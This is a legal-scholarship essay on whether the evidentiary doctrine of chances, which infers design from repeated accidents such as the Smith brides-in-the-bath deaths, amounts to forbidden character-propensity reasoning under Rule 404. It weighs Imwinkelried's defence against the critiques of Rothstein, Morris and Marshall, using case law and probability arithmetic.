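# Whether the Doctrine of Chances Is Character-Propensity Reasoning in Disguise

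## The ban on character evidence and the inference from repeated accidents

The doctrine of chances, which some writers call the doctrine of objective chances, is an argument about repeated incidents. One drowning, one house fire or one gun that goes off in a struggle may be bad luck. Lawyers who use the doctrine argue that when several such incidents befall the same person, it is unlikely that all of them were innocent, and that a jury may consider this improbability when deciding whether the incident on trial was an accident. The standard illustration is the 1915 English murder trial of George Joseph Smith, three of whose wives had died in their baths.

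The doctrine of chances is in tension with an older rule. Common-law courts generally exclude evidence offered to show that a person did something because they are the sort of person who does it. In a burglary trial, the prosecutor may not call neighbours to testify that the defendant is a born thief, or prove his earlier burglaries so that jurors will draw that conclusion themselves. English judges were already excluding such evidence in the seventeenth century. If the doctrine depends on the assumption that the person tends to do this kind of thing, judges who admit evidence under it break the ban while claiming to respect it. Evidence scholars have disagreed for decades about whether the doctrine depends on that assumption.

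### What Rule 404 forbids

In American federal courts, the ban is in Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under Rule 404(a)(1), as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article IV. Relevance and Its Limits* (2023), a party may not use a person's "character or character trait" to prove that the person acted in accordance with it "on a particular occasion". Lawyers call such proof character evidence. Under Rule 404(b)(1), a party also may not use "any other crime, wrong, or act" to show what a person is like and then argue from that to what the person did on the occasion in question. Evidence of incidents other than the charged act, which is the one the court must decide, is called other-acts evidence, whether or not those incidents led to charges.

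Most of the difficulty comes from Rule 404(b)(2), which allows other-acts evidence "for another purpose" and gives nine examples: motive, opportunity, intent, preparation, plan, knowledge, identity, absence of mistake, and lack of accident.

The provision containing those nine words and phrases is a "mere clarification" and not a set of exceptions, according to the law professor Hillel Bavli (2022) in *An Objective-Chance Exception to the Rule Against Character Evidence*, and the drafting history supports him. Rule 404(b)(1) forbids inferring a person's character from another act and then inferring the charged act from that character. Evidence that supports the charge through a different inference falls outside the prohibition, so it needs no exception. The Advisory Committee that drafted the rule wrote in its original note that proof of another purpose "does not fall within the prohibition".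 Where the drafters did want exceptions, they labelled them as exceptions, as in Rule 404(a)(2), under which a criminal defendant may prove his own good character. Bavli writes that many American judges nevertheless read the nine words and phrases as exceptions, and admit an earlier crime whenever a prosecutor can attach the word "intent" to it. He gives the example of courts that admit a defendant's earlier drug crimes to prove knowledge or intent in a new drug case. Since a 2020 amendment, prosecutors must state in a pretrial notice the "non-propensity purpose" of the evidence and how the evidence bears on it.

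Suppose a man on trial for theft had earlier stolen the tools he used to commit it. Proof of the earlier theft helps to show a plan, and the jurors can follow the reasoning without judging his honesty. Now suppose the earlier theft had nothing to do with the later one, and the prosecutor offers it to show that he took the second item on purpose. It seems to show this only because a man who meant to steal before probably meant to steal again. That is the forbidden character inference, even though intent is a permitted purpose. In *State v. Skillicorn* (2021), the Oregon Supreme Court applied a state rule with nearly the same wording and held that evidence relying on this inference is inadmissible even when a lawyer offers it for one of the listed purposes.

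This matters for the doctrine of chances because "lack of accident" is on the list. If the list consisted of exceptions, a prosecutor could settle the dispute by pointing to that phrase. Because the list only clarifies the ban, a judge has to ask how repeated incidents disprove an accident and whether that reasoning depends on the person's character. Even if it does not, the judge may exclude the evidence under Rule 403 if a danger such as unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value.

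### Why courts keep character out

The usual defence of the ban concedes that character is relevant. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the US Supreme Court explained that judges exclude it because it seems to "weigh too much with the jury". Bavli separates two dangers. One is that jurors will punish people for who they are, or for something they did on another day. American judges often say that "we try cases, rather than persons", and a juror who decides that the accused is a brute may stop caring whether he committed the assault he is charged with. The other is that jurors will give character evidence too much weight. If they learn that a man on trial for drug trafficking has five arrests for trafficking in the past five years, they may treat the arrests as almost proving the charge, although people don't behave that consistently.

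The Oregon Supreme Court gave a longer list in *Skillicorn*, with four harms on it.

- The opposing party has to answer allegations beyond those in the case, sometimes with little warning. An English court was already complaining in 1684, in *Hampden's Trial*, of "raking into men's course of life" for matters that a defendant could not come prepared to meet.
- The jurors lose the thread. Before they can use the other incident they must settle what happened in it, and the parties end up fighting a trial within a trial.
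- Jurors become prejudiced. They may want to punish the earlier wrong, particularly if the person got away with it, or to prevent the next one. They may also cease to presume the defendant innocent, or worry less about a reasonable doubt because the person in the dock is no innocent anyway.
- Jurors overestimate how well past conduct predicts conduct on one particular day, and reach a verdict on a false assumption.

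Evidence of other incidents causes as much surprise and distraction when a lawyer invokes the doctrine of chances as when a lawyer openly argues from character. If the doctrine deserves different treatment, the difference must lie in prejudice and overvaluation. Edward Imwinkelried, the American evidence scholar whose account the Oregon judges followed, ties each of these to one step of the forbidden inference. Inferring character from the other act tempts jurors to punish the person for that character, and inferring the charged act from character tempts them to trust a poor predictor. Imwinkelried defends the doctrine on the ground that it takes neither step and relies instead on the improbability of so many accidents.

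### Three drownings and a hunting trip

Smith was a thief and swindler who went through eight marriages, several of them under false names. *The Brides in the Bath* (Brooke, 2016), a retelling by a former judge of the English Court of Appeal, describes the three that mattered at the trial. Bessie Mundy, who had inherited £2,500, made a will in Smith's favour and died in her bath at Herne Bay in July 1912. Alice Burnham also made a will in his favour, and he insured her life for £500; she died in a bath in Blackpool in December 1913. Margaret Lofty died in a bath in Highgate, London, in December 1914, one day after the wedding and hours after signing her will. Before each death Smith took his wife to a doctor and spoke of fits, frailty or headaches. In Blackpool he turned down the first lodgings on offer because they had no bath. Coroners' juries attributed the first two deaths to misfortune,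 and Smith might have continued if Burnham's brother had not read about Lofty in the *News of the World* and gone to the police.

The Crown tried Smith at the Old Bailey in June 1915 for the murder of Bessie Mundy alone. Its leading counsel, Archibald Bodkin, opened the case on the facts of her death. On the second morning, with the jury out, he asked the judge, Mr Justice Scrutton, for permission to prove the deaths of the other two women. He wanted to use them to rebut the defence that Mundy had died by accident, not to argue that Smith was a likely murderer. Edward Marshall Hall, for Smith, replied that the Crown had not made out even a prima facie case on Mundy's death (enough evidence to call for an answer) and could not use the other two deaths to make up for that. Scrutton allowed the evidence.

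The jurors therefore heard about three deaths, though they were deciding only one. Scrutton told them in his summing-up that, without eyewitnesses, there was no direct evidence of what had happened in the bathroom, but that they could still act with reasonable certainty, according to a press cable headed *British and Foreign News*. He mimed how a man might lift a woman into a bath and force her head under, and invited the jurors to climb into the empty baths, which were exhibits, and try it themselves. He added that they were free to consider any other way it might have been done. The jurors took 22 minutes to convict.

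On appeal, in *Rex v. Smith* (1915), Lord Reading described the other two deaths as evidence "tending to show that the act charged was committed with design". He relied on *Makin v. Attorney-General for New South Wales* (1894), in which infants' bodies had been found in a couple's garden. Lord Herschell held there that a prosecutor may not prove other crimes to show that the accused is the kind of person likely to have committed this one, but may prove them if they bear on whether the charged act was designed or accidental. The modern American rule contains both the same prohibition and the same permission. The defence in *Smith* also argued that, even if the Crown could mention the other deaths, it should have proved only that two more women were found dead in their baths. Lord Reading rejected that too, and allowed proof of the surrounding circumstances.

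That ruling makes *Smith* a less pure example of the doctrine of chances than its fame suggests. A will signed days or hours before a death, a life insurance policy and a visit to the doctor to plant a medical history are evidence of motive and preparation, and they would count against a husband who had lost only one wife. The doctrine concerns only the improbability that one man would lose three wives in this way by accident. As Brooke notes, the appeal judges also found that the Crown had a prima facie case on Mundy's death, so they did not have to decide whether the coincidence alone would have been enough to support the prosecution.

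John Henry Wigmore's hunting story illustrates the bare coincidence better. Wigmore wrote the American treatise on evidence to which Imwinkelried traces this use of the doctrine. Two men, A and B, are out hunting, and a bullet from B's gun whistles past A's head. A is willing to believe that B aimed badly or tripped. Shortly afterwards it happens again, and on the third occasion the bullet hits A. A immediately concludes that B shot at him deliberately. Wigmore reasoned that a gun rarely discharges towards a companion by accident, and that an unusual cause may explain one bullet but becomes a worse explanation of them all with each repetition. He treated the conclusion as a probability, "perhaps not a certainty", whose strength depends on how easily the same act could recur innocently in the same circumstances, so three stray bullets from a nervous beginner are weaker evidence than three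 from a marksman.

A knows nothing about B's past and has not been told that B is violent, so the example appeals to those who think the doctrine of chances does not rely on character. Still, A concludes that B wanted to hit him, and had presumably wanted to all afternoon. Whether the ban on character evidence covers that kind of desire depends on two terms that lawyers often use interchangeably.

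### Character and propensity

A propensity is a tendency to act in a certain way that makes one such act more likely given another. Character ordinarily means more than that. In its note on a neighbouring rule, the Advisory Committee observed that character has traditionally been treated mainly in "moral overtones of good and bad", as with honesty or peaceableness, though it acknowledged that morally neutral traits, such as a driver's incompetence, also come up. A person can have a propensity that no one would call a character trait, such as always going down a particular staircase two steps at a time. Someone who sees them do it on Monday will expect it on Tuesday, but won't think worse of them for it.

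Rule 406 permits proof of a habit to show that a person acted in accordance with it on a particular occasion. Character evidence cannot be used this way under Rule 404. The committee took the distinction from McCormick's treatise, which defines character as a generalized description of a person's disposition and habit as a regular response to a repeated, specific situation. American courts therefore allow some inferences from how a person tends to behave. But decisions often use "propensity" and "character" as synonyms, and the Oregon Supreme Court adopted a definition of character as a "disposition or propensity" towards certain types of behaviour.

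B's wish to hit A is a propensity in the plain sense, because if the first shot was deliberate, a second deliberate shot is more likely. But it may not be a character trait, since a man with a grudge against one companion can be gentle with everybody else. The doctrine of chances could therefore depend on a propensity and still be lawful, if the ban covers only character traits. Under the Oregon definition, the ban covers any reliance on a propensity. Part of the dispute over the doctrine is about which definition the rule contains, and probability theory cannot settle that part.

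### Odds and likelihood ratios

Probability theory can settle whether the inference uses a propensity at all. The tool for this is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to handle in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare two rival hypotheses before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A ratio above 1 favours the first hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 favours the rival. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence leaves the odds unchanged and is irrelevant under Rule 401, which requires relevant evidence to make some fact of consequence more or less probable.

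Wigmore's example of the hunters can be worked through with invented numbers. Suppose that before the trip, A would have put the odds that B means to shoot him at 1 to 100. Suppose also that the chance of a bullet passing close to A's head that morning is 0.5 if B means to shoot him and 0.02 if he does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.02 = 25, so a close shot raises the odds to 25 to 100, or 1 to 4. A should now think there is a one in five chance that B means to shoot him, which is enough to justify alarm, although bad aim is still the likelier explanation.

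For the second bullet, A needs to estimate how likely another near miss is if B meant the first one, and how likely it is if he did not. Neither probability has to equal the corresponding one for the first shot. A man who has fired at his companion once and missed will very probably fire again. A man who slipped once may be clumsy or carrying a faulty gun, which would make a second accident less surprising than the first. Statisticians call this dependence between incidents, which here means that learning that one incident was deliberate changes the probability that another was.

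The same two probabilities matter in a courtroom. Imwinkelried's defence emphasises how improbable the series is if every incident was an accident. Paul Rothstein, in *Comment*, a reply to another defender of the doctrine, objects that the two probabilities differ only because guilty people repeat their crimes.

The Crown asked a jury to find that Smith had murdered Bessie Mundy partly because two later wives had died the same way. Does that inference depend on supposing that Smith was inclined to kill his wives?

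## The argument that improbability does the work, not character

Imwinkelried argues that the doctrine of chances is not character-propensity reasoning in disguise. He taught evidence law at the University of California, Davis, wrote a two-volume treatise on other-acts evidence, and has defended the doctrine for more than thirty years. In *The Use of Evidence of an Accused's Uncharged Misconduct* (1990), he warned that letting prosecutors routinely invoke it to prove intent would threaten the ban on character evidence. In *A Brief Essay Defending the Doctrine of Objective Chances* (2020), he urged reformers to keep the ban and improve how courts administer the doctrine. He holds that judges can admit evidence of repeated incidents and still respect the ban, provided that lawyers and jurors keep to one particular line of reasoning.

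### Two chains of inference

Imwinkelried compares that line of reasoning with the one that Rule 404(b)(1) forbids. The names in this table are only labels for his two diagrams.

| | Character chain (forbidden) | Coincidence chain (permitted) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The accused committed another, similar act | Other, similar incidents involved the accused |
| Intermediate step | The accused has a bad character or a disposition to do such things | So many accidents are objectively improbable |
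| Conclusion | The accused acted in keeping with that character on the charged occasion | One or some of the incidents were not accidents |

In Smith's case, a juror who follows the character chain reasons that Smith drowned Burnham and Lofty, that he is therefore a man who murders his wives, and that he murdered Mundy too. The coincidence chain starts from the fact that three women drowned in their baths while married to the same man. Because a man would almost never lose three wives this way by accident, the juror concludes that somebody probably caused at least one of the deaths.

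Imwinkelried compares this with a familiar rule in negligence cases, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In an extract from his 1990 article that a Harvard casebook prints after *Rex v. Smith*, he points out that jurors in those cases decide whether a negligent act is the most likely cause of an injury, and that under the doctrine of chances they decide whether a human act is the most likely cause of a death.

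Imwinkelried argues that the coincidence chain avoids both prejudice and overvaluation. Jurors can follow it without asking what type of person the accused is, so they are less tempted to convict him for his character. In *Admitting Evidence of an Accused's Uncharged Misconduct*, he concedes that some jurors will ask anyway, but he thinks the danger is considerably smaller when the reasoning doesn't require it.

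As for overvaluation, jurors who follow the coincidence chain make no prediction from character, which psychologists have mostly found to influence conduct far less than the situation does. They use their experience of life to decide whether the prosecution's or the defence's account is more plausible, as judges tell them to do in almost every trial. In 1990 Imwinkelried claimed only that this reduces the risk of overvaluation, but in the later article he says there is no such risk. The earlier claim is easier to defend, because a juror who is guessing how common an event is can overrate a coincidence as badly as a criminal record. Most jurors have a fair idea how often wives drown in their baths, but hardly any know how often infants stop breathing.

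Imwinkelried argues that reasoning under the doctrine of chances requires no assumption about whether the accused is good or bad. Even if the accused were as evil as the serial killer Dahmer, the prosecutor couldn't use the doctrine against him without an unusual series of similar incidents. If the accused were Mother Teresa, and witnesses had testified without contradiction to her goodness, the prosecutor could still use the doctrine against her if she had been through such a series.

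He also wants jurors to hear the argument only in this form. *Criminal Minds* (2017) includes a sample instruction for a trial in which police have twice found cocaine in the accused's car. The judge tells the jurors that innocent people sometimes find themselves in suspicious circumstances, and asks them to consider how likely it is that this would happen to an innocent person twice.

In *Skillicorn*, the defendant argued with his girlfriend, then drove a truck into her parked car and a neighbour's. He blamed a malfunction. The prosecutor proved that weeks earlier, after another argument, he had sped through the same neighbourhood and ended up on a grassy knoll. On appeal the state defended this evidence under the doctrine of chances, but at trial the prosecutor had told the jurors that when Skillicorn "gets angry, he acts out", as he had done before. Imwinkelried agrees with the Oregon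 Supreme Court that this was plain character reasoning and that the conviction could not stand.

### When a series counts as a coincidence

Imwinkelried accepts use of the doctrine only when the incidents are similar and there are more of them than an innocent person would normally encounter.

Rule 404(b) doesn't generally require similarity. A prosecutor in a murder trial may prove that the accused bribed a witness, an act nothing like murder, because the bribe suggests a guilty conscience. The doctrine of chances requires similarity because dissimilar events don't amount to a coincidence. In *People v. Winkler* (2020), a man on trial in California for stabbing his wife claimed self-defence, and prosecutors wanted to prove that his previous wife had died in a suspicious traffic accident. The appeal court refused to apply the doctrine, largely because the two women had died in such different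 ways. Imwinkelried thinks the Oregon judges could have decided *Skillicorn* on the same ground, since speeding onto a grassy knoll and ramming two parked cars are different types of event.

Imwinkelried borrows a method from statistics for the frequency condition. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the US Supreme Court considered whether officials had discriminated against a group in selecting jurors. Imwinkelried follows the evidence scholar David Barnes's reconstruction of the Court's reasoning. A judge works out how many members of the group would have served without discrimination, counts how many did serve, and determines how probable it is that chance produced the gap. A large enough gap supports an inference about the officials' state of mind, though the judge assumed nothing about it when counting. Imwinkelried thinks the doctrine of chances works in the same way. The judge estimates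 how often an innocent person would experience this type of event and compares that with how often the accused did.

This brings him into conflict with the Oregon court. The judges in *Skillicorn* indicated that an earlier incident counts only if the accused says that it too was an accident. They imagined a man who claims to have taken something by mistake but has two proven thefts behind him. It makes no sense to ask how likely it is that all three takings were mistakes when two are known to be thefts. Imwinkelried replies that the judge should count events of the same type and ignore what anyone says about intent until the counting is done. He accepts that, if intent plays no part in the count, proof that an earlier incident was deliberate is unnecessary and prejudicial, and that in many cases the judge should keep it from the jury. A prosecutor who relied only on the doctrine could tell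 jurors that another wife had drowned, but not that the accused had drowned her.

That is consistent but odd, because most people would think the case against Smith much stronger if they knew for certain that he had murdered Alice Burnham. On Imwinkelried's account, that knowledge adds nothing to the coincidence, so its force must come from some other kind of reasoning.

### Martha Woods and the choice of comparison group

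The doctrine entered American law through the trial of Martha Woods for the murder of Paul, the eight-month-old foster son she was planning to adopt. Paul had died of cyanosis, a lack of oxygen that turns the skin blue. Woods said his death was an accident, while prosecutors said she had smothered him. Their medical expert, Vincent DiMaio, put the chance of smothering at 75%, which alone left considerable room for reasonable doubt. The prosecutors therefore proved that nine children in her custody had suffered at least twenty cyanotic episodes over twenty-five years. According to Quimbee's case summary, *United States v. Woods*, seven other young children in her care had died since 1945 in circumstances that suggested smothering. The jury convicted her of first-degree murder and seven other charges, including attempted murder (Winter, 1973, *United States v. Woods*). On appeal, the defence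 told the Fourth Circuit that no published American decision had expressly endorsed the doctrine. The majority relied on English precedents and held that the other episodes helped to show that someone had killed Paul.

Nobody required the prosecutors to show how often children have such episodes innocently. In the 1990 extract, Imwinkelried assumes for the sake of argument that 2% of American children have an accidental cyanotic episode over twenty-five years, while 20% of the children in Woods's custody had a cyanotic episode. He concludes that either a human being caused at least one of the episodes or Woods is one of the unluckiest people alive.

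Percentages alone don't establish that. If Woods had cared for ten children, 20% would be two of them. If each child had an independent 2% risk, two or more of the ten would fall ill by chance in about one in sixty such groups. That is uncommon, but many people look after ten children in twenty-five years. If she had cared for fifty, 20% would be ten children, and ten or more would fall ill by chance in about one in twenty million such groups.

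The number of episodes needs the same care. A child with a heart defect may turn blue repeatedly, so twenty episodes should not be counted as twenty separate coincidences. Nine affected children is a better count, though an inherited condition might link some of those cases if the children were related. Imwinkelried notes that congenital heart disease kills many infants, but he still finds the numbers in *Woods* suspiciously high.

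He would let the judge rely on common sense for events that it suggests happen once in a lifetime, such as a wife's drowning in her bath. For other events he wants prosecutors to produce data from a public health agency or a published study, and he criticises the many courts that have never asked for any. He observes that such data usually overstate how often innocent people suffer an event, because the totals include both known and undetected crimes. This makes the accused's record look less unusual, so he thinks the error favours the defence.

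But the comparison can also be unfair to the accused. Imwinkelried's standard is the average innocent person, who has far fewer opportunities for misfortune than someone who fosters infants for decades. Courts have applied the doctrine to owners whose buildings keep catching fire, and a landlord with two hundred old buildings can expect more fires than a family with one house. The accused should be compared with innocent people who had as many opportunities for misfortune. But the group can also be too narrow. If Smith's judge had compared him only with husbands who insured their wives, obtained wills in their own favour and soon afterwards lost the women in the bath, the group would have been mostly murderers, and Smith's record would have looked normal. The group should match the accused in innocent circumstances that lead to more incidents, but not in anything that only guilt would explain.

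### One or some

On Imwinkelried's account, even a well-chosen comparison supports only the conclusion that one or some of the incidents were not accidents. In *An Evidentiary Paradox* (2006), he accepted that some incidents in a series may well be accidental and that nothing in the doctrine's logic singles out the charged incident.

Arithmetic by Andrew Morris, a critic of the doctrine, helps to explain why Imwinkelried concludes only that "one or some" of the incidents were deliberate. Suppose that each of three incidents has a 95% chance of having been deliberate, independently of the others. The chance that all three were accidents is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000, so at least one was almost certainly deliberate. But the chance that all three were deliberate is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, and it falls with each added incident. Jurors who become more confident that every incident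 was deliberate as the series grows must be assuming that the incidents are connected. The obvious connection is the accused, and a juror who relies on it is close to reasoning that he did it once and so did it again. Imwinkelried's narrower conclusion avoids that step.

*Henthorn* concerned the death of Toni Henthorn, who fell more than a hundred feet from a cliff in Rocky Mountain National Park in September 2012. She was on an anniversary trip with her husband, Harold, the only witness. At his murder trial, prosecutors also proved two earlier incidents. In 1995 a car crushed his first wife, Lynn, while the couple were changing a tyre at night on a remote road. In 2011 a heavy beam from the deck of Harold and Toni's cabin struck Toni on the neck. Investigators decided at the time that Lynn's death was an accident, and medical staff thought the same of Toni's injury. Evidence about Lynn's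 death took up about two of the prosecution's six days. The jury convicted Henthorn, and the trial judge sentenced him to life in prison.

The Tenth Circuit upheld the conviction. In *United States of America v. Harold Arthur Henthorn*, Chief Judge Tymkovich (2017) wrote that the reasoning rests on "a logic of improbability". He said jurors might draw conclusions about Henthorn's character but did not need to do so to find the earlier incidents relevant. He was inclined to agree with the trial judge that the doctrine of chances is just a name for a common-sense observation about strings of improbable events.

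The case meets Imwinkelried's conditions rather loosely. A falling car, a falling beam and a fall from a cliff are about as different as the two deaths in *Winkler*. Tymkovich found them extraordinarily similar because each happened in a remote place with Henthorn as the only witness, and because he gave inconsistent accounts each time. He also cited the large insurance payments on both deaths, the hurried cremations, and Henthorn's scattering of both women's ashes at the same spot. He did not estimate how often innocent husbands experience such a series of accidents. Much of the evidence would have been damning even if Toni had been Henthorn's only wife. Henthorn stood to collect more than $4.7 million, told a ranger he had visited the park once before, though phone records showed eight or nine visits, and had a map in his car with an X at the place where she fell.

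The trial judge's instructions took the jurors further still from the coincidence chain. He admitted the earlier incidents only after finding that a jury could reasonably conclude that each was deliberate, and he told jurors to ignore any they decided were accidents. On Imwinkelried's theory, jurors weigh the incidents together before they decide what happened in any one of them. In *Henthorn* they had to decide first that Lynn's death was murder, which left no coincidence to weigh. To infer Toni's murder from Lynn's, a juror would then need either a common plan, for which the insurance was some evidence, or the forbidden inference. Tymkovich relied on an earlier decision in which his court had conceded that proof of a previous gun offence involved "a kind of propensity inference", but had allowed it because jurors did not need to make a general finding of bad character. On this defence,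 unlike Imwinkelried's, jurors do rely on a propensity, but the propensity does not amount to character.

In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Henthorn's public defenders, Grady and Sanderford (2017), quoted Imwinkelried's 2006 concession that the doctrine cannot single out the charged incident, and objected that the trial judge had let jurors infer that all three incidents were deliberate. They went too far in reading the doctrine as showing that one or some of the incidents, "but not all", were deliberate, since the arithmetic they took from Morris puts the chance that all three were deliberate at 86%. The defensible conclusion is that at least one was. Their main objection was that this conclusion does not bear on Toni's death in particular, so the evidence was irrelevant to the charge. According to Westword (2022), the Supreme Court refused in 2018 to hear the case, so it never ruled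 on whether a jury can infer from a suspicious series that a particular act was deliberate.

### What jurors think about and what the inference needs

Imwinkelried's defence depends heavily on the point that jurors can follow the coincidence chain without considering the accused's character, which he takes as a sign that the reasoning doesn't involve character. But people rely on facts they never think about. A parent can read a fever off a mercury thermometer without knowing that mercury expands when it warms, but the reading would be worthless if it didn't. A better way to find out whether the coincidence chain needs a disposition is to take the disposition away and see whether the inference still works.

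Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten wives who drown in the bath was murdered, and that a husband who has murdered one wife is no more likely than anyone else to murder the next. If Smith's three wives all drown in the bath, the chance that at least one of them was murdered is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 27%. The chance that "one or some" were murdered does rise with the number of drownings, but it would be the same for three women whose husbands never met. Three accidental drownings would be an astonishing misfortune for one man, but this doesn't help the argument, because on these assumptions three murders by one man would be rarer still.

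Yet Imwinkelried compares one man's losses with those of the average husband, and the comparison is informative only if some common factor links the drownings. That factor may be innocent. A faulty water heater that Smith took from house to house might have poisoned all three women, just as an inherited illness might have linked the children in Woods's care. The incriminating explanation is that Smith was more inclined than other husbands to drown a wife, which is a propensity whether or not the jurors put it into words.

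The Mother Teresa example shows that jurors can begin without any view of the accused's character, but that doesn't distinguish the doctrine of chances from character reasoning. Jurors can begin character reasoning the same way, because its first step is to infer character from the other act. If Mother Teresa had committed three earlier thefts, they would be evidence of dishonesty despite her reputation. The Dahmer example is more useful because it shows that a judge who enforces Imwinkelried's conditions will exclude many ugly but unrelated crimes, which is a benefit even if Imwinkelried is wrong about the logic.

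His point about prejudice may also hold. A juror asked to estimate how often people drown in baths may be less eager to punish Smith for being a brute than one asked to consider what kind of man he is. This is a claim about how jurors react to arguments, so it could be true even if Rothstein is right that the odds differ only because guilty people repeat their crimes.

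## The objection that the odds differ only because guilty people repeat

The claim that the odds differ only because guilty people repeat their crimes comes from a complaint about legal drafting. In *Intellectual Coherence in an Evidence Code*, Rothstein (1995) argued that some of the federal rules give judges contradictory instructions, and he cited Rule 404(b) as an example. A judge who faces a contradiction can follow either half of it, so lawyers can't predict the ruling, and two judges may decide the same facts differently. Rule 404(b) creates this problem if it forbids jurors to infer an act from a propensity but also permits proof of "lack of accident" that jurors can use only by making that inference.

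### The argument step by step

Rothstein's case against the doctrine of chances comes down to four steps.

1. Repeated incidents point to guilt only if a guilty person is more likely than an innocent one to be involved in many of them.
2. A guilty person is more likely to be involved in many of them only if guilty people tend to repeat what they did.
3. Without that tendency the disparity vanishes, and the series is no evidence against anybody.
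4. Anyone who treats the series as evidence of guilt therefore relies on a propensity.

The doctrine depends on comparing how probable the evidence is if the defendant is innocent with how probable it is if he is guilty. Lawyers who invoke it dwell on how rarely an innocent husband loses three wives in the bath. But an event that rarely happens to innocent people is not evidence of guilt if it happens just as rarely to guilty ones. If the Crown had proved that lightning had struck George Joseph Smith twice, the jurors would have learned nothing about how Bessie Mundy died, because murderers are no more likely than innocent men to be struck twice.

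The drownings differ from the lightning because we assume that a man who has drowned one wife is more likely than other husbands to drown another. Suppose he isn't. The jurors had to decide only whether Smith murdered Mundy. If he did, he was still no more dangerous than any other husband when he later married Alice Burnham and Margaret Lofty, so they were no more likely to drown than if he hadn't murdered her. Their deaths therefore can't help a juror decide whether he did.

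Imwinkelried opens one of his articles with a remark from an American appeal court, that people envy a man who wins the lottery once but "the one who wins it twice is investigated". The suspicion is reasonable because someone who has found a way to cheat can use it again. If the only way to cheat were to steal a ticket from a particular drawer, and somebody locked the drawer after the first draw, a second win would be no reason to doubt the first.

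The tendency must also have existed at the time of the charged act. Burnham and Lofty died after Mundy. If Mundy drowned by accident, and her £2,500 gave Smith the idea for the later murders, then he murdered two wives but was innocent of the only murder the jury convicted him of. Jurors who treat the later deaths as evidence about the first assume that he was already willing to kill in July 1912.

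The word "only" in the argument is slightly too strong, because people learn from accidents. A husband who has found one wife drowned is unlikely to leave the next one alone in a bath, and a foster mother who has watched an infant turn blue will watch the next infant more closely. A murderer has no such reason to take care, since he knows that the first death was not an accident. So a second drowning could count a little against a husband even if murderers never repeated themselves, because innocent husbands would take more care. Jurors who reason this way rely on how people in general behave after a disaster and assume nothing about the accused in particular. But this can't explain why the case against Smith seems so strong, since nobody thinks him guilty mainly because an innocent man would have been more careful.

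### What Morris and Marshall add

Andrew Morris's arithmetic showed that a growing series of incidents can make jurors surer of every one only if they assume the incidents are connected. His 1998 criticism was mainly about what judges do. He calls the ban on character reasoning "fictitious" in his article's title, and Marshall (2005), in *The Character of Discrimination Law*, quotes his view that it "has little effect on how courts decide cases". Morris thought judges had already relaxed the ban, by admitting propensity evidence as proof of intent or some other permitted purpose, while scholars were still debating whether it should be relaxed. If he is right, the doctrine of chances is one of several labels under which courts routinely admit propensity evidence.

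Marshall looks for the same inference in employment discrimination suits. An American employer can generally dismiss a worker for a bad reason or for no reason, but not because of the worker's race, sex, religion or age, so these suits often depend on the employer's motive. In one of her cases, Lightolier dismissed Bernard Abrams, a fifty-nine-year-old who had worked there for fifteen years, after he mishandled an account. The company replaced him with a man of about forty. The jurors heard that Abrams's supervisor had made remarks about age and had mistreated other older employees, and they found for him. The appeal court upheld almost all of the verdict without mentioning Rule 404.

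Marshall asks what connects the other act to the act on trial, and she finds three connections that don't depend on anybody's character.

- Experience. A man who injured his stepson six weeks before beating him to death can't easily claim that he didn't know such a beating was dangerous.
- A plan made in advance. If other evidence shows that the defendant had prepared a scheme, the scheme implies that he acted on purpose.
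- A relationship with one person. Earlier assaults on the same victim tell jurors about the state of affairs between those two people.

None of these usually helps the plaintiff in a discrimination suit. The employer knew he was dismissing someone, needed no scheme to do it, and has a defence if he simply disliked this particular employee. The plaintiff is left with the assumption that an employer who was biased before was probably biased again.

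Marshall's clearest illustration is an employer who turns down a thousand applicants in a row for discriminatory reasons. He could in theory consider the next applicant fairly, but we don't believe he will, because we infer from the thousand refusals that he is a consistent sort of person. Marshall argues that without this inference, his history would give us no reason to suspect him more than any other employer. She says the same of the doctrine of chances, which she thinks is the model for hiring statistics. She finds the reasoning sensible, but it still depends on a propensity.

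Marshall cites *Castaneda v. Partida* as an authority for using such statistics, and Imwinkelried treats the same decision as a model of reasoning without character. Both can be partly right. The gap between the expected and the actual number of jurors bears directly on whether the officials discriminated in their selections as a whole. To use that gap to explain why they passed over one particular person on one particular day, a juror also has to assume that whatever produced it affected that decision.

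*The Misuse of Rule 404(b) on the Issue of Intent* makes the same claim about drug trials, where prosecutors often prove old drug offences to show that the defendant meant to commit a new one. According to the paper, "there is no propensity-free chain" from one to the other, because the old offence bears on the new one only if the defendant's behaviour follows a fixed pattern. That seems right about intent, but less obviously right about knowledge, which Marshall's category of experience can cover. A man whom the police have already questioned about a bag of cocaine in his car knows what cocaine looks like and has a reason to check the car before he drives it again.

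Marshall adds to Rothstein an account of the damage done when courts rely on propensity and deny it. In *Becker v. ARCO Chemical Co.*, an age discrimination suit, an appeal court excluded proof that the employer had used deception in dismissing an earlier employee, who was too young for the age discrimination law to protect. The court reasoned that jurors could use this proof only for the inference that Rule 404(b) prohibits. It did not object to proof of the employer's earlier discriminatory comments, though jurors would use that in the same way. In *Heyne v. Caruso*, a waitress said that her employer had propositioned her and dismissed her the next day for refusing. The appeal court held that jurors could consider his harassment of other women when deciding why he had dismissed her, but not when deciding whether he had propositioned her. He had propositioned other women but had not dismissed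 any in retaliation, so jurors could use his earlier conduct only on the question to which it was less relevant.

Marshall thinks courts should still admit the evidence. Employers seldom confess to bias, and plaintiffs often have little else to offer, so she thinks the ban should give way and courts should openly acknowledge that they are making an exception. One can therefore accept Rothstein's logic and still want jurors to hear about the other incidents.

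### Logical need and psychological slide

Critics of the doctrine make two different complaints, sometimes together. The psychological complaint is that jurors who hear about three drownings will start to think about what kind of man Smith is, whatever the judge tells them. The logical complaint is that no juror, however disciplined, can infer Smith's guilt from three drownings without assuming that he had a tendency to drown wives.

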